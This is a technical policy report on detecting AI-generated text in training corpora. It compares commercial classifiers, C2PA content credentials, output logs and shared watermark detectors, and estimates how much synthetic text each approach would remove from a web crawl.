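Vendors of commercial detectors advertise almost perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests largely support these claims for text that a chatbot writes from a simple prompt.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews. Four language models wrote a matching passage for each. The study tested three commercial tools. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.2% and missed up to 4.5%. An older free classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78%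 of the human passages, depending on the genre.

These results understate the detectors' error rates, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they then used to measure errors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram still missed only about 2%.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three tools. It first used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages from simple prompts, and no tool missed more than two. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the tools missed between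 10% and 18%. Scientific imitations were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's.

Zero errors in 495 passages is limited evidence, since a detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.6% would get the same result about one time in 20. At that rate, a filter would discard about 7 million human pages from an average crawl. Visokay and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged only two. Pangram gave the researchers free credits but had no say in the study.

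The leading tools still disagree about some real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study partly by Pangram staff, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had cleared. GPTZero cleared 108 of the flagged articles and flagged 10 of the others. At least one tool was wrong about each of these 118 articles, but it isn't known which one.

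### What happens when a new model appears

A classifier learns patterns in the text of the models it was trained on, and new models produce different patterns. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured the effect in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of points, then wrote a new abstract from the list. The researchers trained small classifiers on these texts and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

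Classifiers trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85%, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2026. These were also the two models whose word frequencies differed most from those of any earlier model from the same company.

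Classifiers trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This matters more for a web corpus, which contains text from every model since ChatGPT's release, than for a journal, whose authors may have stopped using GPT-4.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version in Epoch AI's test. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap after the release of GPT-5.4, when Pangram labeled only 34% of that model's abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

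The same version of Pangram thus caught every passage in one test but missed most in part of another. The task probably explains much of the difference. An abstract rewritten by a model keeps the human author's facts and technical terms, and scientific prose is already formulaic. A product page written by a chatbot from a one-line request is more like the text produced by Epoch AI's simple prompts, so a classifier should do better on much of the web than on abstracts.

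Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues used abstracts from 2010 to train a method for estimating the share of AI-written sentences in a collection. When applied to abstracts from 2020, it estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences, though the true share was presumably near zero. Training on newer human writing would help, but examples collected from the web may now include synthetic text.

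### Rewritten, short and non-English text

Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Rewriting affects some multilingual classifiers just as badly. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports that one such classifier scored between 86 and 95 out of 100 on text translated into another language and back, but between 48 and 68 on text paraphrased by a generative language model.

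Classifiers can also flag human text that was lightly edited with AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts after a language model made extremely minor changes to them, and GPTZero flagged 65%. Both companies have since updated their tools. Some detectors now label such cases "mixed," but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence results as AI. A developer that wants to keep human essays with corrected grammar should probably ignore the "mixed" label.

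The best classifiers handle short text better than watermark detectors do. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words, and it missed at most 0.5% of the AI-written ones. Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text's watermark in only 39% of prose passages roughly twice as long. The tests used different texts and thresholds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer with every rival's watermark key would still want a classifier for short text. Below 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages in one genre, GPTZero missed many more AI passages, and Originality.ai gave no result for some passages.

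Languages other than English are a bigger weakness. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars detected 15% of AI texts in eight other languages, Pangram's free classifier detected 36%, and Pangram 4 detected 71%. The texts came from models of around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample were in languages the researchers had no test texts for. Pages with no English make up 37% of the usable web, so the weakness is serious for a developer training a multilingual model.

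Even in English, a good benchmark result may not carry over to the web. Binoculars caught 73% of the fully AI-written texts in a sample from RAID. But Visokay and colleagues estimated that on web pages its detection rate was about the same as its false positive rate, so its flags were hardly better than chance.

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes forensic detection, which looks for signs of a model's work after someone has removed its marks, optional. It notes that such methods "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's quality requirements. A signatory that offers a forensic detector may limit access to verified experts. Puccetti similarly recommends classifiers only as a possible supplement to watermarks and metadata. Both sources address how people could check where a text came from, which requires more accuracy than filtering a corpus does.

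### Filtering a million documents

Suppose a developer has a million documents and 30% are synthetic. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would remove 285,000 of the 300,000 synthetic texts and 7,000 of the 700,000 human ones. In general, if s is the synthetic share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share that remains synthetic is

s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

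Here that is 15,000 out of 708,000, or about 2%. The table compares this imaginary classifier with real ones. The figures for Pangram's free classifier combine its detection rate on RAID with its false positive rate on English web pages, both from Visokay and colleagues. The last two rows use Nakajima and Mizuno's results and assume that a single model wrote all the synthetic text.

| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate | Synthetic share after filtering | Human texts lost |
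|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary good classifier | 95% | 1% | 2.1% | 7,000 |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 25.8% | 63,000 |
| Pangram's free classifier, English | 72% | 4.5% | 11.2% | 31,500 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, rewrites by GPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.02% | 2.7% | 140 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, rewrites by Muse-Glimmer | 20.3% | 0.02% | 25.5% | 140 |

OpenAI's 2023 classifier would have been almost useless, since it would have discarded 63,000 human texts to lower the synthetic share by 4 percentage points. The free classifier would remove most of the synthetic text, but also a noticeable amount of human writing. Pangram's commercial version would remove very little human text, but how much synthetic text it removes depends on which model wrote it. If the model were Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would leave about as much synthetic text in the corpus as the 2023 classifier would.

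The commercial version would cost about $36 million to run on the usable pages of one crawl, at the average of 2.3 cents per passage that Jabarian and Imas paid Pangram. A large developer would more likely negotiate a license or train its own classifier.

Training its own classifier would have another advantage, because vendors design their tools for a different job. Pangram says some of its internal models catch nearly all disguised AI text, but it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. That is the right choice for Pangram, because its customers judge individual writers.

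Wrongly filtering out a human text does less harm than wrongly accusing a student, because the model can usually learn the same facts and phrases from other pages. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would reduce the remaining synthetic share from 8% to about 2%. A developer might accept that improvement even if the false positive rate rose from 1% to 5% and the filter discarded 35,000 human texts instead of 7,000. At a university, a 5% false positive rate would mean wrongly accusing one in 20 honest students.

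### When the errors fall on one group

This tolerance depends on the lost texts resembling those that remain. Suppose 14,000 of the 700,000 human texts are by people writing in a second language. If a classifier flags 30% of their texts and 0.4% of everyone else's, its overall false positive rate is still about 1%. The filter would look excellent to the developer, even though it would remove nearly a third of that group's writing from the model's training data. If early model collapse removes rare material first, such a filter would speed up the loss it is meant to prevent.

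It is unclear how much of the bias that Liang and colleagues found remains in current tools. The seven detectors they tested are now old, and predictability tests are especially likely to flag text with simple vocabulary. But neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported separate results for non-native writers, and the human writers Epoch AI included were all well known.

Other differences in error rates are easier to measure. Pangram's free classifier flagged 7.9% of English pages from before 2022 on the best-connected sites and 2.7% on the least connected. The false flags clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates as well as prose affected the classifier's results. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of bilingual pages, about a tenth of the free classifier's rate. A developer could find such problems by running its filter on old crawls and checking the results for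 each language and kind of site, and could then set separate thresholds. But old crawls don't identify non-native writers, so the developer would need essays from known authors to check for bias against them.

Classifiers can also miss more synthetic text in some fields than in others. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. A filter with that pattern would leave more synthetic text in medicine than in other fields, and false medical claims can do serious harm. Low detection rates have a similar effect in smaller languages, which have less human text to dilute the synthetic pages that remain.

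### Sharing labeled outputs

Developers could help improve one another's classifiers by sharing texts they confirm their own models wrote. They might not need to share many. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each classifier on 3,164 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites, and training on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites raised the detection rate for that model from 3.8% to 97.4%.

A rival can already collect a few thousand texts by paying for access to a model, so sharing is mostly useful for providing what rivals can't buy. One example is permission, since Nakajima and Mizuno left Claude out of their study because of Anthropic's requirements and the way they planned to use the outputs. Another is text from retired models, which outsiders can no longer generate but which is still on the web. Developers also know how people use their models, so they could write sample prompts that resemble real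 requests without revealing anyone's conversations.

Having good examples of every model's text would not necessarily produce one good classifier. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their classifiers on each text and flagged it if any one did. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because false positives add up across classifiers as they do across watermark keys. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and training on all the available rewrites did not fix this. Setting stricter thresholds for the 23 separate classifiers worked better. It reduced false positives to the single classifier's level and missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. These classifiers were small networks with 125 million parameters, and a large developer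 might do better with a bigger one.

Ren and colleagues' classifier can adapt to new models without labeled examples of each one. It receives some text that is certainly human and a large unlabeled batch, then looks for a rule that accepts all the known human text and as little of the batch as possible. The method relies on patterns shared by texts from one model, which are easier to see in thousands of texts than in one. On scientific abstracts that a model had rewritten to evade detection, it caught 93.3%, while Pangram caught 27.0%. A developer with billions of unlabeled pages is much better placed to use this method than a teacher with one essay, which weakens the case that developers need one another's help.

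However, the same rule could reject human writing that has changed since the known examples were written, such as text with new slang or subjects. The researchers propose reversing the roles, so that known AI text is the fixed sample and the classifier learns what current human writing looks like. A developer would need reliable examples from the models whose text is in the batch, which its rivals could supply.

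## Can C2PA credentials or output logs identify text?

A developer with a reliable record of where a text came from would not have to judge the text by its style. The record could be attached to the text as a signed note, or the developer whose model wrote the text could keep it in an output log.

### A signed note that any program can check

The main standard for signed notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations. The EU code requires signed metadata without naming a standard, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA's fits the description. The note is called a manifest, or Content Credential. In its explainer, C2PA describes roughly these steps:

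1. The program that creates or edits a file lists facts about it, such as where it came from, what changes the program made and whether AI was involved.
2. The program adds a hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if the content changes at all.
3. It signs the list and the hash with a private key.
4. Any program that later opens the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

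A valid signature proves that the signer had a particular private key, but not who the signer was, so the manifest includes a certificate that links the key to a known product. C2PA (2025) chose X.509 certificates, the same kind that secure websites use, and keeps a public trust list of the authorities that issue them. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, conforming products must sign with a certificate that traces back to this list, and conforming checkers must consult it.

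Signed credentials solve the interoperability problem for files. A developer can check a rival's files on its own machines without a secret key or the rival's permission, and with no limit on queries. Supporting twenty issuers instead of one adds almost no false positives, because a person can't produce a valid signature by accident. As with the signed watermarks described earlier, checking a credential does not help anyone forge one.

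What a credential reveals depends on the program that wrote it. C2PA says that it does not judge whether the recorded facts are true, and that anyone can remove the credential from a file. A missing credential therefore reveals almost nothing. Old files are also a problem because a credential without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) argues that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Filtering a corpus is much less demanding than those uses.

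### Fitting a credential into text

Some documents can carry a C2PA credential. C2PA added support for e-books and Office documents in November 2023 and for plain text in December 2025, according to the version history in its specification (2026). Version 2.4 of the specification, which was current in July 2026 according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), has three methods for text. The company Encypher describes them in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

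The first method, for web pages, puts the credential or a link to it in the page's head, a part of the HTML code that browsers read but don't display. The website's software would normally have to add the credential, and would record the use of AI only if it had that information. A site that shows each visitor a different advertisement might have to sign every version, because any change to the signed part of the page breaks the match with the hash.

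The second method puts a marked block in a comment or at the top of a structured file, such as computer code. This could be useful because watermarks are weakest in code. But the hash covers the exact contents of the file, so fixing one line makes the credential invalid.

The third method hides the credential in plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. They normally select a version of the character before them, such as a colored or a black-and-white heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of the credential into one variation selector and put the sequence at the end of the text. The sequence can survive copying and pasting.

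But someone who copies a paragraph from the middle of the text leaves the credential behind. If they copy the ending, they copy the credential too, but it no longer matches the shortened text. The credential can also be much larger than the text. Variation selectors are three or four bytes each, so a 5,000-byte credential would add nearly 20,000 bytes to a 1,000-token article of about 4,000 bytes. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements this method, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

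*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a note for the Unicode Technical Committee, points out that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. The committee had recently discussed a proposal for two invisible characters that would declare the use of AI. The committee generally agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in a document's formatting, and that invisible characters can disrupt searching and other text processing. Constable and Hadley accept that such disruption is unlikely given where C2PA places its invisible characters.

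Six months after C2PA added the method, the EU code stated that free-form text "cannot transport metadata", so its drafters apparently did not regard the method as a solution. The code therefore requires signatories to put both signed metadata and a watermark in documents that can hold metadata, but only a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Anthropic similarly watermarks Claude's text and attaches C2PA credentials to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images.

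### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA also has a method called soft binding for finding a credential after someone has removed it. The signer puts a copy of the credential in an online repository. A checker can then find the copy using either an invisible watermark that identifies the item or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the content that changes little after small edits. C2PA's implementation guidance mentions text as a format for which such repositories are useful.

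A fingerprint can link a text to one particular record, unlike an ordinary text watermark such as Claude's, which carries no information about the conversation. One method on C2PA's public list of soft-binding algorithms divides a text into overlapping four-character sequences, so "overcast" gives "over", "verc", "erca" and so on. In the usual version of this technique, each sequence produces a string of 256 ones and zeros, and the fingerprint takes the most common value at each position. Changing one word changes only a few of these strings, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. The method counts two texts as a match if their fingerprints differ in at most 32 positions.

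According to the list's description, this fingerprint survives light edits and formatting changes but not paraphrasing. The method also fingerprints overlapping 512-character sections so that it can match an excerpt.

In November 2026 the list included ten methods that work on text. Six came from one small company, WritersLogic, and none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Only one entry listed an online service where a checker could look up a credential. That service uses an exact hash as its fingerprint, so changing a comma would prevent a match.

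C2PA has a standard lookup interface that lets software submit a text, a watermark's value or a fingerprint to any participating repository in the same format. Developers could adapt this format for the shared detection interface that the EU code allows. But C2PA's interface finds credentials, so it can't help with a text that never had one. A developer scanning a web crawl would also again have to send billions of queries.

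### Searching a log of outputs

With an output log, a developer can identify its text by searching its stored output for a match, so nothing has to be attached to the text. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, because paraphrasing defeated the other detectors of the time. They searched a database of 15 million responses by meaning and recognized 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, while wrongly matching 1% of human ones.

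*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a later survey, cites an experiment in which five successive rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. It is unclear, according to the survey, whether the search failed to recognize the same meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning. Repeated paraphrasing matters less for a corpus filter, because few people try to evade one.

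An output log can identify text that is hard to watermark, such as a computer program or a factual summary in which the model had almost no choice of words. It also works at any temperature setting and can match an exact copy of any passage long enough to be distinctive.

However, a log also contains a lot of human writing. If one user asks a chatbot for the text of the Gettysburg Address, the speech enters the log, and every copy of it on the web becomes a match. A user's own essay can also become a match if they ask the chatbot to proofread it. A developer could reduce these errors by ignoring passages found in older crawls and pages that were online before the model wrote the matching response, since those pages can't be copies of it. The proofread essay is harder to rule out, because its author may publish it only after the chatbot has corrected it.

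False matches would also become more common as the log grew. If a developer's models wrote 20 billion responses a day, the log would hold about 7.3 trillion after a year, nearly 500,000 times as many as Krishna and colleagues' database. A human-written text would have far more chances to resemble one of them, so the developer would need a stricter similarity threshold, which would miss more paraphrases.

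### What a log would cost

Storage is affordable for a large company. At four bytes per token, those responses would fill about 15 petabytes a year. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte each month, keeping one year's output would cost about $3.5 million a year, not counting backups or making it searchable.

Storing one 256-bit fingerprint per response instead of the text would reduce the total to about 230 terabytes, but searches would often miss excerpts. Adding fingerprints for overlapping sections, as in WritersLogic's method, would raise the total to nearly 2 petabytes. Searching by meaning usually requires storing several hundred numbers for each passage, which can take up as much space as the text.

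Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage. Chatbots write medical letters, legal complaints and messages to partners, and a permanent log would keep them all. Even a service that returns only yes or no could expose someone. A government with a leaked memo could check whether a chatbot helped write it, then order the developer to identify the user.

The EU code makes logging optional and does not consider it sufficient on its own to meet the law's requirements. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft had required it "where necessary". The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mentions concerns about privacy, security, cost and scale. A signatory that chooses to keep a log must:

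- store only output, not users' prompts
- protect journalists' sources
- give users control over what it records and how long it keeps the records
- delete the records once they have served their purpose.

Under these rules, the log would lose old responses and those of users who opt out. If a developer deleted records after 90 days, an article generated in January and published in June would have no match. The code sets no maximum period, so a developer could argue that it needs to keep records indefinitely to recognize old text, but users might not accept that. Keeping only fingerprints would reduce the risk but not remove it, since anyone with a copy of a private letter could still test whether it matched.

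Sharing a log with rivals would make these problems worse. Giving them the text itself would reveal users' private material and provide a large collection of outputs for distillation. The developer could avoid that by answering rivals' queries about the log, but the queries would again expose the rivals' choice of training data. Sharing fingerprints would let rivals search for matches on their own machines, but the developer could not take back a fingerprint if a user later asked it to delete the text.

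### One article's route into a corpus

Suppose a developer uses every method at once. Its chatbot writes a 1,000-token article about Lisbon's trams for a travel company. The developer watermarks the words, keeps the article in its log, hides a credential at the end of the text and also offers the article as a signed Word file.

An employee pastes the chatbot's text into the company's website editor, leaving the Word file and its credential on a laptop. A colleague then cuts the first 200 tokens. The hidden credential still has a genuine signature, but its hash no longer matches the article. The watermark remains, but its signal is slightly weaker, with z falling from 6.3 to 5.7 in the earlier green-list example.

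The website publishes the article as a page, and a crawler copies it. Another developer downloads the crawl and extracts the readable text, which normally discards the page's HTML head and any credential in it. The developer probably also deletes invisible characters, because a credential hidden in them could otherwise become thousands of meaningless tokens in the training data.

| Stage | Credential in Word file | Hidden credential in text | Watermark (z) | Match in developer's log |
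|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot writes the article | Valid | Valid | 6.3 | Exact |
| Employee pastes the text into the website | Left behind | Valid | 6.3 | Exact |
| Colleague cuts 200 tokens | Left behind | Readable but invalid | 5.7 | Partial |
| Crawler copies the page | Left behind | Invalid, if the website kept it | 5.7 | Partial |
| Second developer extracts and cleans the text | Left behind | Probably deleted | 5.7 | Partial |

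Only the watermark and the log can still identify the article in the corpus, and the second developer needs the first's help to use either. The second developer could keep a little more information by checking for credentials before it extracts the text. It could do this without anyone's cooperation because Common Crawl keeps the original HTML, and even an invalid credential would be a useful clue that the article began as chatbot output. The same check would find more credentials in PDFs and Office documents, which people often publish as complete files with their metadata intact.

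## How much synthetic text would full sharing still miss?

Credentials are usually lost before text reaches a training corpus, and output logs are hard to share, so an agreement between developers would mostly involve sharing watermark detectors. Even if every willing developer joined, the detectors would find only text that was watermarked when a model wrote it and still has enough of the watermark to detect.

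### Which developers mark text

As of December 2026, three large developers watermark at least some of their models' text. Anthropic has the broadest policy, since it marks text from every model on its current list, wherever customers use them.

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It also watermarks text from Google AI Studio, Antigravity, and the Gemini API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their own software. This information comes from *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, where someone who had said that API text was unmarked posted a correction after checking with "the team". The correction gives no start date, so it is unclear how much older API text a detector could recognize.

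OpenAI marks much less text. Its announcement of October 5, 2026, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. ChatGPT's text has a watermark by default only in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn watermarking on, but *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is off by default. OpenAI accepts applications to use its text detector from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, so a rival developer that wanted to filter synthetic text out of a corpus would not qualify.

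Developers that sign the EU code promise to mark text, but they can deploy the marking later. OpenAI had signed by August 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio. Meta and Microsoft have also signed, according to Nemecek and colleagues. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes how Meta marks images but doesn't mention Meta marking text.

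A company that uses SynthID, Google's watermarking technology, may not use it for text. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID watermarks, but doesn't say for which media. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but its own method, textGrain, for text, so Google's text detector can't read ChatGPT's watermark.

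| Developer | Text marked by default | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All current models, worldwide | Output from before marking began; six older models at unusual settings |
| Google | Gemini apps, API, AI Studio and Antigravity | Start date for the API unclear |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU | Both products elsewhere; API text unless the customer turns marking on |
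| Meta and Microsoft | Unclear, though both have signed the EU code | Unclear |
| Mistral, xAI and the main Chinese developers | Unclear | Unclear |

### Text from before marking began

A shared watermark detector can't identify text generated without a watermark. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of crawled pages contained synthetic or AI-edited text in August 2026. Anthropic had only just begun watermarking and OpenAI had not started, so almost none of that text could have had a watermark from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google unless Gemini generated it.

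This backlog will take years to become a small share of all synthetic text. If crawls stay the same size, the synthetic share keeps rising by 8 percentage points a year, and new synthetic pages replace only human-written ones, the synthetic share will reach 32% in August 2027. Only a quarter of the synthetic pages will then date from after August 2026, and that fraction will reach half in August 2029. In practice, new pages will also replace some of the old synthetic ones, which would bring that date forward.

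Watermark detectors are therefore most useful for newly published pages. For older pages, a developer would have to rely on classifiers or on any logs that rivals had kept of their output.

### Text with too weak a watermark

A watermark can also be too faint to detect, especially in short or factual text. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, at a 1% false positive rate, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The EU code does not require watermarks on code snippets or on outputs shorter than 200 tokens, so participants could comply with it without marking such text.

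Detection also varies by language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official languages of the EU and ran its detector on the text that its model wrote in response. The detector found 69.0% of the watermarked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. Strengthening the watermark for languages with lower detection rates raised those rates.

Some of this weakness comes from extra randomness, which OpenAI wanted so that the same prompt could produce different answers. In textGrain, the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then makes a fresh random draw from that set. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. One set might give "overcast" 80% and the other 20%, so the average stays at 50%. Someone with the key can work out which word the chosen set favored, but the model will have picked the other word one time in five. *textGrain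 watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, finds that this randomness makes the watermark harder to detect.

Editing does more damage. In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate to 17%. Translation by an unmarked model can remove a watermark completely. Some people also remove watermarks on purpose. Nemecek and colleagues describe a tool advertised as erasing Claude's watermark, which gained more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Stars indicate interest in the tool but don't show how much text people have put through it.

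### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Anthropic can watermark Claude's text because Claude runs only on computers where Anthropic or its partners control the software. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them with their own software. The watermarking methods described so far all work in the step that picks each token, which is part of that software and not of the parameters. As InfoQ points out, people who host a model themselves control that step, so they can leave the watermark out.

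Even companies that do add a watermark would be hard to cover. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that offer the same open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and each watermark its output with their own key. A person checking a text would have to ask a hundred services about one model. A developer that had all the keys could run every test itself, but each test would add a chance of a false positive. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.23%, it would have to raise its threshold, and a text with 60% green tokens would have to be about 415 tokens long to be detected, instead of 200.

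One possible answer is to build the watermark into the parameters, so that the model produces it whatever software people use. Souverain describes several ways to do this:

- Gu and colleagues (2023) trained a student model on text from a teacher that used an ordinary watermark. The student learned to favor the same tokens without any special software, and the teacher's detector could recognize its text.
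- Xu and colleagues (2024) added the watermark during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. They trained the model and a detector together, to make the text both good and recognizable.
- Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) made small random changes to the parameters with the strongest effects. They then rounded all the parameters to a less precise format, which makes the changes harder to attack.
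- Block and colleagues (2025) added a little random noise to the parameters of a single layer. The noise is the key, and because it is small it hardly affects the quality of the text.

Watermarks in a model's parameters may survive rounding, trimming and further training better than other kinds do. But Souverain assessed the main types of watermark against the four qualities that EU law requires (reliability, interoperability, effectiveness and robustness) and found that none yet had all four. He recommends more research on watermarks inside the model.

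Reading these watermarks can also be expensive. An ordinary detector's simple arithmetic is enough for Gu and colleagues' student model, but Block and colleagues' detector has to run the watermarked model, because it checks whether moving the parameters in the direction of the noise would make the text more probable. Just running a model with 7 billion parameters over the 20.7 trillion tokens used for JoyAI-LLM Flash would take about 2.9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the job would cost about $400,000, compared with less than $600 for an ordinary watermark. The developer would have to repeat the job for every open-weight model with such a watermark.

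Sharing the key would be riskier too. A rival with the key to Claude's watermark could remove it from only one text at a time, but someone with the key to Block and colleagues' watermark could subtract the noise from the parameters and publish an unwatermarked copy of the model. A developer would therefore have more reason to answer queries than to hand over the key, though scanning a corpus would then be slower.

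A better method would also help only with future models. People have already downloaded today's open-weight models, and developers can't add a watermark to those copies. Anyone who disliked the watermark in a new model could keep using an old one.

### A rough estimate

An invented example shows how these gaps combine. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 300,000 are synthetic, and that:

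- participants' models wrote 60% of the synthetic documents, or 180,000
- 70% of those still have a readable watermark, which leaves 126,000
- the shared detectors find 90% of the readable watermarks, or about 113,000.

The share of synthetic text that the detectors catch is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 38%

If the developer removes those documents, about 187,000 of the remaining 887,000 are synthetic, so the synthetic share falls from 30% to 21%. This ignores false positives, but a 1% false positive rate would barely change the result.

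The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Synthetic text caught | Synthetic share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 21.0% |
| Participants wrote all the synthetic text | 63% | 13.7% |
| All of participants' text keeps a readable watermark | 54% | 16.5% |
| Detectors find every readable watermark | 42% | 19.9% |
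| Detectors find only half of the readable watermarks | 21% | 25.3% |

Participation matters most in this example because it has the most room to improve. Perfect detectors would lower the synthetic share by about one percentage point, while full participation would lower it by more than seven. But full participation is impossible as long as people run open-weight models without watermarks. If such models produced a quarter of all synthetic text and every other developer joined, the corpus would still be 18.4% synthetic.

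The 70% figure is probably too high for today's web. Suppose ChatGPT wrote half of the participants' new text and 15% of its output came from the EU. If API customers left watermarking off and the other participants watermarked everything, only 57.5% of the participants' new text would have a watermark, even before any editing. OpenAI could cover much of the rest by watermarking ChatGPT's text worldwide, as Anthropic does with Claude's.

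For a whole crawl, which includes old pages, the figure would be lower still. If a quarter of the participants' text dated from after marking began, and 70% of that quarter kept a readable watermark, the detectors would catch about 9% of the synthetic text. Removing it would take the corpus from 30% synthetic to 28%. Gemini's older watermarked text would raise the share caught somewhat.

The 90% figure is realistic for long English prose, judging by OpenAI's result for 400-token passages. It is too high for many other pages, including short ones and those in languages such as Romanian.

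### Adding a classifier

A developer could remove everything that the watermark detectors flagged, then run a classifier on the remaining documents. The table uses the error rates from the earlier comparison of classifiers, on the assumption that a classifier detects the remaining synthetic text as well as it detects other synthetic text.

| Classifier | Synthetic share with classifier alone | Synthetic share with classifier and shared detectors |
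|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, if all synthetic text resembled Muse-Glimmer's | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| Pangram's free classifier, English | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Imaginary classifier with 95% detection and 1% false positives | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Shared detectors lower the synthetic share by 9 percentage points when the developer has no classifier, but by less than one point when it has an excellent one. They help most when the developer's classifier is poor, or in languages and subjects where classifiers do badly.

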